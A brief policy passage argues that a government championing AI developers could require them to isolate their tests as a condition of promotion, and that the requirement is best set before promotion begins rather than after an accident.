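A government that champions AI developers could also refuse to promote any that do not isolate their tests, which would give the firms a commercial reason to do so. The best time to set that condition is before the promotion starts. If the government adds it after an accident, foreign buyers will reasonably wonder why it was not there when they signed.
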